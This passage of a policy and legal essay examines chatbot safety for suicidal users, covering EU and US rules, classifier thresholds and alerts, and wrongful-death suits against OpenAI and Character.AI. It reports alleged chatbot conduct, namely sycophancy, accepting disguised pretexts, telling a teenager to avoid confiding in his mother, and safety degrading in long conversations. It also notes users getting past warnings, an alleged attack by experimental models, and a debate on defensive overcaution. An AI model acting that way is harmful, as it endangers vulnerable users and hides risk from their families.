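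The argument from autonomy applies least to children, but protecting them also has drawbacks. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for an American technology think tank, opposes blanket bans and compulsory age checks and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. A teenager who can't talk to his parents would gain little from parental controls, and a ban wouldn't help him if a chatbot was the only place he could ask for help.

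### What "unregulated" meant in March 2023

When Pierre's story became public, the EU's AI Act was still a draft. Chai did not need a regulator's approval to release the app and had no chatbot-specific duty to test it on people in crisis. Moore and colleagues point to the same gap in the United States, where therapists need training and a licence but a company can offer a chatbot for the same conversations without either.

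But "unregulated" did not mean that no law applied. The EU already had data-protection law and rules against unfair commercial practices, the latter dating from 2005, as The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* notes. The eight American states suing OpenAI also rely on general laws against consumer fraud, not on laws about chatbots. Laws of this kind mostly allow an authority to act once a company has misled or harmed somebody. None of them obliged Chai to find out beforehand what its characters would write to a suicidal user. (Whether a company must pay after a death is a separate question, for the courts.)

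### European rules

The AI Act now applies to chatbots mainly through Articles 5 and 50. Zarkos (2026) explains in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* that Article 5 prohibits certain manipulative or deceptive practices and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age, if conditions on distorted behaviour and harm are met. Article 50 requires a company to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. Fraser adds that the Act doesn't classify companion chatbots as high-risk, so the heavier duties on testing and risk management don't apply to their makers.

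Disclosure probably wouldn't have helped Pierre much. He hoped that Eliza would save the planet because he believed technology could, so he seems to have known that it was a machine. Article 5 is more relevant, but an authority would have to show that the chatbot met the Act's conditions, which is difficult while people still dispute its part in his death.

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed stricter rules in its KIDS Act, which would require companies to avoid features that simulate relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rules would cover general chatbots as well as companions. According to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*, the proposal would also require companies to test and monitor chatbots, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb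 Dependency?*, asks how a company could test for a harm that may take months to appear. The MIT and OpenAI trial illustrates the difficulty, since four weeks of light use did not settle the main question.

For adults, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act in November 2026. Key4biz's *Compagni AI*, an Italian opinion piece, explains that Article 17 would require companies to offer a simple way to switch off features that encourage compulsive use, including simulated relationships. Parliament and the member states still have to consider both proposals.

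### American rules

California's main law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. That probably includes ChatGPT, because the definition depends on what a product can do and the exceptions cover only narrower tools, such as customer-service bots.

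SB 243 forbids a company from offering such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company has to publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

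Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill within hours of signing this one. It would have kept chatbots from under-18s unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Requiring certainty could have amounted to a ban, because even the improved GPT-5 fell short in about 9 per cent of cases involving suicide on OpenAI's own difficult tests.

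In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which lawmakers named after Adam Raine and Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) lists OpenAI among its supporters. It replaces the earlier duties towards minors with much more demanding ones. A summary in National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* includes these:

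- Companies must establish users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.
- Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot that children may use, they must assess and document the risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them.
- By default, children get at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day.
- Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively, encouraging them to rely on it emotionally or discouraging them from telling an adult about a safety concern.

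The law also requires independent audits, but it exempts companies with revenue under $500 million from at least part of that duty until 2032. This spares small firms a large expense, though Chai's history suggests that small firms can need audits too. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start in July. Unless the old duties towards minors survive until then, children could have less legal protection for six months.

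New York's governor signed a law on 28 October 2026 that, from January, prohibits "unsafe" companion features for under-18s, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) quotes a policy analyst, Justine Gluck, who doubts that the law makes clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot that tells a frightened child she was brave to speak up could be flattering her or responding as a good counsellor would.

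Congress has moved more slowly. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 in April 2026 for the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companion chatbots and require age checks. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the bill defines a companion as a chatbot "designed to simulate" friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT for general use, so the bill's central ban might not have covered Adam Raine's case. A competing bill, the CHATBOT Act, relies more on parental controls and consent, according to Nhando's *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (2026). In late October, the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

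Federal regulators can at least demand information. The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots* notes that in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the possible harms of their chatbots. The order didn't set a standard for releasing chatbots.

### What the rules would have required in the two cases

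The table treats each rule as if it had been in force where and when Pierre and Adam Raine used their chatbots.

| Rule | Status at the end of 2026 | Pierre, an adult using Chai | Adam Raine, 16, using ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Disclosure that Eliza was an AI, unless obvious; no prohibited manipulation | The same, with his age as a possible vulnerability |
| California's SB 243 | In force | A suicide protocol and referral to a crisis service | The same, plus break reminders if OpenAI knew his age |
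| Adam's Law | Most duties begin in July 2027 | An age check, or a child's protections for everyone | Risk assessment before release, default time limits, parental controls |
| New York's law | Begins in January 2027 | Nothing | No flattery, claims of emotion or encouragement of secrecy |
| GUARD Act | Bill | Mainly disclosures | Exclusion, if ChatGPT counted as a companion |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal | Nothing | Testing, and no design likely to create emotional dependence |
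| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | A way to switch off the simulated relationship | Nothing beyond the KIDS Act |

SB 243 would have changed more for Pierre than for Raine, because OpenAI says ChatGPT already referred Raine to help. A referral message alone might not have been enough for Pierre, since Vice still got harmful answers from the app after Chai added one. Adam's Law matters more in Raine's case because it also covers what the chatbot writes between referrals. His parents say ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family see how much danger he was in, which is close to the conduct the law tells companies to prevent.

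However, most of the new duties protect only minors. Pierre and Sophie Rottenberg were adults, and OpenAI's estimate covers users of every age. Lawmakers have reasons to limit the duties to minors, since adults have a stronger claim to choose for themselves and a rule for everyone would restrict many people who are in no danger. But age is a poor measure of how well someone in despair can resist a chatbot that agrees their situation is hopeless.

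The Digital Fairness Act tries to help adults, but only those who turn off addictive features themselves. Several members of the European Parliament object that this leaves the responsibility with the user, The Brussels Times reports, and some want these features off by default. Under the Commission's version, Pierre would have had to open the settings and turn off the part of Eliza he had become attached to.

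## How safeguards work during a conversation, and how they fail

Suppose someone writes to ChatGPT, "I don't think I'll be here next month." The sentence could be about suicide, a terminal illness or a new job. Several safeguards might act on it: the model's own training, a program that screens messages, a human reviewer, and an alert to a parent, a friend or the police. Each can fail, and the Raine case has examples of most of the failures. OpenAI has changed several of these safeguards since Adam Raine died.

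### The model's reply

The first safeguard is the model's training. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), since early 2023 the company has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the user's feelings and steer the user towards help. If a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT should refer them to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain.

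The model may fail to detect danger. OpenAI gives the example of a person who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. In August 2025, ChatGPT might have responded as if he were being playful and encouraged him by asking curious questions.

The model may also detect the danger and still reply badly. OpenAI says it trains the model to refer users to crisis help, so the more than 100 referrals it claims Raine received probably came from the model, not from a separate filter. OpenAI argues that Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. In Edelson PC's complaint, however, the chatbot suggests an innocent reason for his questions, then accepts that reason when he gives it.

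Even the number of referrals is in doubt. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI's figure covers both "crisis resources and trusted individuals". *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, in The Free Press Journal, says the Washington Post found 74 warnings against suicide in account data from the family's lawyers. Both counts could be right, since a suggestion to talk to a relative isn't necessarily a warning. But neither count shows what ChatGPT wrote next. Outsiders may eventually be able to check this, because OpenAI reported in December 2025 that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts under seal.

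How a chatbot should reply to a user who discusses suicide is a moral question as well as a technical one. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when a user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm. This would have prevented the most dangerous replies they allege, but it would also cut people off just as they disclose how bad things are. A compromise is to refuse to give information about methods but keep talking, which OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to do.

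The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide until May 2024, when the company dropped the rule to increase engagement. The guideline they quote doesn't fully support their claim about the rule, because it covers requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm and doesn't clearly cover a user who confides that he is suicidal.

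Their criticism of the newer rules is stronger. They allege that ChatGPT had to refuse requests for copyrighted text outright but only had to "take extra care" with suicide. They also allege that the rules required it to "assume best intentions" and barred it from asking users what they meant. If that is accurate, ChatGPT couldn't ask the person in the opening example why he won't be here next month, which is the most useful question.

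### The classifier and its threshold

A screening filter uses a classifier to score how likely a message is to contain self-harm content. The filter acts when the score passes the operator's threshold. OpenAI also has a router that can move sensitive parts of a conversation to a different model from the one the user selected.

The Raines' complaint gives unusually detailed figures for one user. OpenAI's system allegedly flagged 377 messages in Adam Raine's conversations for self-harm. The number rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The classifier's confidence was above 50 per cent for 181 of the messages and above 90 per cent for 23. So an alarm set at 90 per cent would have gone off 23 times, and one set at 50 per cent 181 times. (These scores rate the content of a message, so 50 per cent doesn't mean an even chance that Raine was about to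 harm himself.)

According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped any of his conversations, and the last photograph he sent, which his parents believe made his intention plain, scored 0 per cent for self-harm. Yet in the reply that the lawyers quote, ChatGPT wrote that it knew what he was asking. If both details are accurate, the classifier failed to detect a danger that the chatbot acknowledged in its reply, and the reply did not set off an alarm either.

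OpenAI has acknowledged that harmful content sometimes gets through because a classifier underestimates how severe it is, and says it is adjusting the thresholds.

### Why most automatic alarms would be false

Because so few users are at risk, even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. This is called the base-rate problem. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 per cent is exactly right, 1,500 of every million users are at risk. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not. Only about 12 per cent of the people it flags would be at risk.

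Raising the threshold makes the alarms more reliable but misses more people. The rates in this table are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | At-risk users caught | At-risk users missed | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flagged users at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Medium (60%, 0.1%) | 900 | 600 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| High (30%, 0.01%) | 450 | 1,050 | about 100 | 82% |

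The right threshold depends on what it triggers. The low one is reasonable for displaying a helpline number, because a person who doesn't need it can ignore it. It would be terrible for calling the police automatically, because among 800 million weekly users it would send officers to about eight million people a week who were not at risk. The high threshold would prevent nearly all of those visits, but would miss 70 per cent of the people in danger. An engineer can measure how many mistakes of each kind a threshold produces, but someone still has to decide how many unnecessary police visits are acceptable to find one person in time.

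Human review can make the alarms more reliable. Suppose reviewers look at everyone flagged at the low threshold, recognise 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the others. They would raise 1,714 alarms per million users, and 71 per cent would be correct. But with 800 million users, they would have to read about nine million cases a week, which at five minutes each would take about 19,000 full-time staff. Most of the intimate conversations they read would be from people in no danger.

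The base-rate problem is a much weaker excuse when the same person sets off the classifier repeatedly. In the example, one flag means a 12 per cent chance that the user is at risk. A second flag would raise it to 92 per cent if the two errors were independent. They usually aren't, since a novelist writing about suicide might set off the same false alarm every day. Even so, hundreds of flags over several months, as the Raines allege, are far stronger evidence than one. Their lawyers claim that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for such patterns. If so, the company could have responded to Adam Raine without raising an alarm over every sad message.

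### When to tell the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban an account, and the company might contact the police if the threat was imminent. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. Under this policy, the company would not have called the police about Raine even if reviewers had read his messages.

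A shooting in Canada has since tested the policy on threats to others. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in and near a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The previous June, OpenAI's software had flagged her conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees examined them and some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. The company's leaders decided not to alert them and banned her account.

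OpenAI's threshold for alerting the police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company says it found no credible or imminent planning, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026). CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was cautious because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reporting users raises privacy concerns. British Columbia has sued the company in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

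The software flagged the user's conversations and people read them, so the dispute is about the threshold for telling the police. Requiring an imminent threat makes sense for someone who describes an attack planned for tomorrow, but it can exclude a person who acts eight months later. With a lower threshold, OpenAI would have reported her, along with an unknown number of people who wrote about violence and never acted on it.

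A report might still not have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited her home several times over concerns about her mental health and had once temporarily removed guns. Given that history, they might have taken a warning about her conversations more seriously, or they might have learned little from it. The ban ended her use of the account without alerting police or anyone else who could visit her.

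### Telling a parent or a friend

A family member can often help without the force of a police visit. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions that parents who link their account to a teenager's can get an alert when there are signs of acute distress. Such an alert might have helped the Raines, who found their son's conversations only after his death. According to their complaint, ChatGPT had told him it was wise, for now, to avoid opening up to his mother.

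But the alert reaches nobody if the family hasn't linked the accounts. It could also make things worse for a teenager whose distress comes from his parents, or lead him to use another chatbot. OpenAI gives parents some control without letting them read everything. For example, they can make ChatGPT more cautious about violence and sexual role-play, but this setting doesn't give them access to conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*.

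Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. It also suggests ways for the user to start the conversation himself.
3. Trained reviewers look at the case, ideally within an hour.
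4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message suggesting that they check in. It includes no quotations from the chat.

This is a sensible answer to the base-rate problem, because a person checks each alarm and a false one leads to an awkward phone call instead of a police visit. It also protects the user's autonomy, since nobody has to enrol and the user can remove the contact at any time. But this freedom is also its main weakness, because someone determined to hide their conversations from everyone close to them, as Sophie Rottenberg did, probably wouldn't sign up. An hour can also be too long in an emergency.

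OpenAI could notify a relative without asking the user, which would reach more people who want to keep their distress secret. But some users would stop confiding in ChatGPT, and some relatives would be the wrong people to tell. The case for an alert without consent is stronger for a 16-year-old, whose parents are responsible for him, than for an adult like Rottenberg.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

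On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages could give an answer that violates those safeguards.

Part of the danger in a long conversation is that every reply is another chance for a safeguard to fail. If each reply to a suicidal user has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that 300 replies in a row are all safe is only about 5 per cent, assuming that the errors are independent. A company that tests one reply at a time would measure a 99 per cent success rate, but should still expect about three harmful replies in those 300.

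OpenAI describes a second problem, in which the replies themselves get worse because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". OpenAI doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that a model bases each reply on the text before it. After a hundred intimate, agreeable replies, another is more likely than a sudden change of tone.

The Raines' lawyers cite test results that OpenAI published in August 2025 with GPT-5. GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scored 100 per cent on requests for self-harm instructions when each test consisted of a single message. On tests with several rounds of conversation, it scored 73.5 per cent. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages before its release. The results don't prove this, and the longer tests may have used harder questions. But a perfect score on single messages did not guarantee that the model would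 do as well in a conversation.

Starting a new chat creates the opposite problem, because the chatbot may miss warning signs from an earlier one. A question that looks harmless on its own can mean something else if the same person talked about suicide the day before. ChatGPT had a memory feature when Raine used it, and the complaint alleges that this feature had recorded his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". According to his parents' lawyers, the chatbot still treated his intentions as innocent each time.

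OpenAI has since added safety summaries to ChatGPT, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT consults them in later conversations if there is a serious concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. In the company's own tests, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so ChatGPT can carry a mistake about a user into a later conversation.

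### How much the replies have improved

OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the October 2025 version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired replies, with the largest reduction for suicide and self-harm. These percentages are relative, so if GPT-4o had given 40 undesired replies in 100 difficult conversations, a 52 per cent reduction would still leave about 19. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77 per cent of replies, so even trained professionals disagree considerably about what a desirable reply is.

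OpenAI also reported over 95 per cent reliability in long conversations that month. In May 2026, it announced that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by another 50 per cent. A score above 95 per cent can't rise by half, so the second test must have been different and probably harder. The new measures also made GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, give safe responses 39 per cent more often when risk emerged over several separate chats. These results suggest improvement, but OpenAI chose the tests and defined what counted as success.

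The independent *DelusionEval* results are less reassuring. On its hard cases, GPT-5.4 still failed to discourage users from harming themselves or others in over a third of the replies checked for this.

Some critics think better replies don't fix the underlying problem. Grace Berman, a psychotherapist who works with children, told PolitiFact that people are confiding on a mass scale in "systems that were never designed to be clinicians". Bradley Stein, a child psychiatrist who has studied how well chatbots judge responses to suicidal people, says chatbots can be an incredible resource for children working through problems. But he called them "really stupid" at recognising when to refer somebody to a person with more expertise, the Oman Observer reported.

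Better replies still matter, because people already confide in ChatGPT and many of them have no therapist. Trusted contacts and alerts to parents also partly answer Stein, though only for people who have set them up. Berman's objection is harder to meet with better training, because if the chatbot becomes a more convincing listener, more people may tell it things they tell nobody else. If the share of harmful replies halved while the number of people confiding in it doubled, the number of harmful replies would stay the same.

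## How courts divide responsibility for the same harm

Families who sue over a death have to fit what happened into legal claims that are much older than chatbots. A judge first decides whether the law allows each claim, and a jury may later decide whether the evidence supports it. The main rulings so far have been about whether the law allows the claims.

### What each claim requires

The details vary between American states. The table gives simplified rules, mostly those of California, where the largest group of suits against OpenAI is pending.

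| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Facts the claim needs | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product's design was unsafe and was a substantial factor in the harm | How engineers trained the chatbot to behave, and whether a safer design was feasible | AI safety |
| Failure to warn | The company knew of a risk, or could have known from the science of the time, and the lack of a warning led to the harm | What the company knew at release and what it told users | AI ethics |
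| Negligence | The company owed the user care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused the harm | Which tests it ran or skipped, and why it released the product anyway | AI ethics |
| Wrongful death | One of the claims above, plus a death and the relatives' own losses | The facts of the underlying claim | Either |

Design defect is a form of strict liability, so the family doesn't have to show that anyone at the company was careless. In California, it can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It can also win by showing that the design contributed to the harm, unless the company proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A jury weighing risks and benefits considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. If research on sycophancy shows that penalizing a chatbot for endorsing false beliefs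 makes it less likely to encourage despair without making it much less useful, the family has a safer design to point to.

The families also point to safeguards that OpenAI already had. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the Raines contrast the company's handling of self-harm with its blocks on requests for copyrighted material. The parents of Bowen Wan, the woman in Seattle who died of a seizure, make a similar argument about medication. Under OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, users can't override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, while the guidance on medical advice has less authority. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* quotes the parents' lawyers: "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed." The comparison shows that OpenAI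 could impose firm rules, but a firm rule might not work as well here, because a request for song lyrics is easier to recognise than a dangerous question about a prescription.

Claims of failure to warn and negligence depend more on what people at the company knew and decided. According to Tech Justice Law, the father of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey alleges in a suit over his son's death that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without meaningful safety testing. A family that sues over a missing warning must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, says, "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it." A jury might believe him, but many people keep using products that carry warnings.

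Some families rely on negligence per se, which lets a court presume that a company was negligent if it broke a law meant to protect people like the victim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four suits that invoke California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A chatbot's reply can read as encouragement, but the families probably have to show that a person or company acted deliberately, and a company that trained its model carelessly may not have intended that reply.

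A wrongful death claim lets close relatives sue for what they have lost. People who survived have to rely on the other claims, and in some states they may also have to show a physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, cites an online gambling case in which a federal court dismissed addiction claims because New York's product liability law requires a physical injury.

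### Garcia v. Character Technologies and free speech

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Her lawyers say it was the first wrongful-death case in the United States against an AI company. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed her claims for design defect and failure to warn to proceed.

The company had argued that its chatbot's output was speech that its users had a constitutional right to receive. According to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the judge let the company invoke its users' rights. She was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech, but she did not rule out the possibility.

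The free-speech argument has some force. American courts have usually rejected claims that a song or a game caused a suicide, partly because artists would otherwise have to write with their most fragile listeners in mind. A chatbot differs from a song because it generates its words for one person, and may do so after that person has said he wants to die. Garcia's lawyers also challenged features of the app, and a court can order a company to check users' ages without deciding which ideas a chatbot may express.

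Lawyers disagree about whether the court decided that a chatbot is a product. Strict product liability covers products but not services. The National Law Review reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's allegations concerned specific design features, whereas Mondaq describes the question as still open. Both descriptions are defensible because, at this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The ruling allowed Garcia to argue her case as one about a product but did not settle the question for trial.

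Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and those of other families before the court reached the merits. The court's earlier ruling is still useful to other plaintiffs, but it doesn't bind judges in California because it came from a federal trial court in Florida.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the defence of misuse

The Raines allege defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. They also claim wrongful death and a violation of California's unfair competition law.

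OpenAI denies the claims, and its answer, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributes the harm "in whole or in part" to Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. A finding that his use caused all of the harm would defeat the claim, and a finding that it caused part of the harm would reduce what OpenAI has to pay, because a California jury can divide fault by percentage. If a jury valued a family's losses at $1 million and assigned 30 per cent of the fault to the user, the family would receive $700,000. The jury would have to judge Raine by the care it could expect of a 16-year-old.

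"Unforeseeable" is the weakest word in that list. Manufacturers generally have to design for foreseeable misuse, and a carmaker can't defeat a claim that its cars are unsafe by telling drivers not to crash. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT since early 2023 to respond to users who talked about suicide, so it foresaw that some would. Its rule against such conversations may help it show that Raine broke the terms, but not that his doing so was unforeseeable. The company has a better argument if it can prove that he disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards.

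A victim's prior illness does not usually excuse a defendant, so OpenAI could be liable for making an existing condition worse even if a healthier person would have come to no harm. But if the jury concludes that Raine would have died when he did even without ChatGPT, the claim fails. Evidence that he had been suicidal for years could therefore help either side.

### The coordinated cases in California

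In November 2025 the plaintiffs in seven other suits asked to have their cases and the Raines' heard together. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request on 3 February 2026, when there were twelve cases. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it. The order put all twelve cases on hold until a judge was assigned, which may explain why Raine objected, since his family's suit was the group's oldest against OpenAI.

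Coordination saves the parties from arguing the same legal points before several judges, who might disagree. Each family keeps its own suit and still has to prove what happened to its own relative, whereas in a class action one outcome covers everybody. Five of the eight cases in the original request concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In all eight, the plaintiffs blamed similar features of ChatGPT, including its memory for intimate details, its human-like manner and its sycophancy.

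By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The February order confirms only the first twelve, so the higher number depends on the local news site's report. Some growth is certain, though. Bernard and Hendrix reported in October that Tech Justice Law expected its four newest cases, including the Habib family's, to join the proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) also covers the Habibs as part of the San Francisco litigation.

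Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. The National Law Review calls a potential ruling for OpenAI "dispositive", meaning it would decide the matter. That seems too strong. Such a ruling would remove the strict liability claims, but a company can provide a service negligently, so the families could still argue that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable care. They would then have to prove carelessness as well as a dangerous design.

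OpenAI could also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies. In lawsuits against social media companies, judges have held that Section 230 blocks claims about users' posts but not claims about a platform's own design.

### Suits by states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Courts in nine states may now consider many of the same claims and reach different conclusions.

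A state has an easier task than a family in one respect, because it can win its main claim, that OpenAI misled consumers about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The attorneys general cite the company's largely abandoned non-profit status, the age ratings it gave its app and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The remedies they seek would not compensate the relatives of someone who died. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties and orders against misleading claims, and that some also want OpenAI to delete data it collected from minors.

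The states' complaints go well beyond chatbots that encourage suicide. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, the states also want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can first guarantee that they are fully aligned with human values. Nobody knows how to give such a guarantee, so the order would amount to a ban, and a court hearing a consumer case may be reluctant to impose one.

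California's attorney general filed his own suit in November 2026, but it concerns a July attack by OpenAI's experimental models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian report from tv3.lt, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem all major AI laboratories face.

### Would liability make chatbots worse?

Miers and Yeh, a law professor and a law student, argue that the threat of lawsuits will lead companies to protect themselves instead of their users. A chatbot could recite the 988 crisis number at any hint of sadness or end the conversation altogether. They warn that this can deepen a person's shame and hopelessness, especially if the person already knows about the crisis line and came to the chatbot for something else. They cite Question, Persuade, Refer, a standard suicide prevention method in which the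 helper builds trust before suggesting other help. They propose considering a legal shield like Section 230 for companies that try to support people in distress.

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* compares chatbot companies to online services before Section 230. A court ruling had left services that moderated their users' posts more exposed to lawsuits than services that ignored them, which gave services a reason not to moderate. A company that tries to help suicidal users might likewise take on more legal risk than one that refuses to talk to them.

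The danger is real, but the comparison is limited because Section 230 protects a company from liability for other people's words, whereas similar protection for chatbots would cover the output of the company's own product. Miers and Yeh also overstate the present risk when they write that liability attaches to any conversation later linked to harm. A family has to prove a defect or a lack of care, and that it caused the harm. When a California jury weighs risks against benefits, OpenAI can present evidence about the people ChatGPT has helped.

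The plaintiffs answer that they object to how OpenAI designed ChatGPT, not to its talking about distress. Matthew Bergman, whose law centre represents the Habibs and several other families, accuses the companies of choosing to "prioritize emotional intimacy over safety". A company could address that complaint by making its chatbot less flattering and possessive, without cutting off any users.

Some of the families' demands come close to what Miers and Yeh fear. The Raines want ChatGPT to automatically end conversations about suicide methods, and the Habibs fault it for continuing to talk to their son after he asked whether he should kill himself. But the Habibs' main complaint is that no person was told. His mother, quoted in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), says that ChatGPT "had twenty-three days to warn a mother". The family also wants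 OpenAI to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that the product is safe.

OpenAI's behaviour since the Raines sued only partly supports the objection. Its alerts to parents and trusted contacts are more careful than giving a hotline number and closing the chat. However, OpenAI has so far faced the threat of liability in these cases but no verdict, and it might become more defensive if it began to lose.

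### What the courts have not decided

The most important open question is whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths. Neither the Garcia ruling nor the order that coordinated the California cases decided it.

California juries ask whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct needn't be the only cause, but it generally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. A family suing over a death must show that the conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor, so it isn't enough to prove that ChatGPT's replies made the death somewhat more likely.

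Suppose that 1,000 people in a similar state of mind use a chatbot, and that 15 of them die by suicide when only 10 would have died without it. The chatbot is responsible for five of the 15 deaths, but each family can show only a one-in-three chance that theirs was among the five. With no other evidence, all 15 families would lose. If 25 people had died, the chatbot would account for 15 of the 25, and every family could show a 60 per cent chance. In general, if the chatbot multiplies the risk by $R$, the probability that it caused a given death is

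$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

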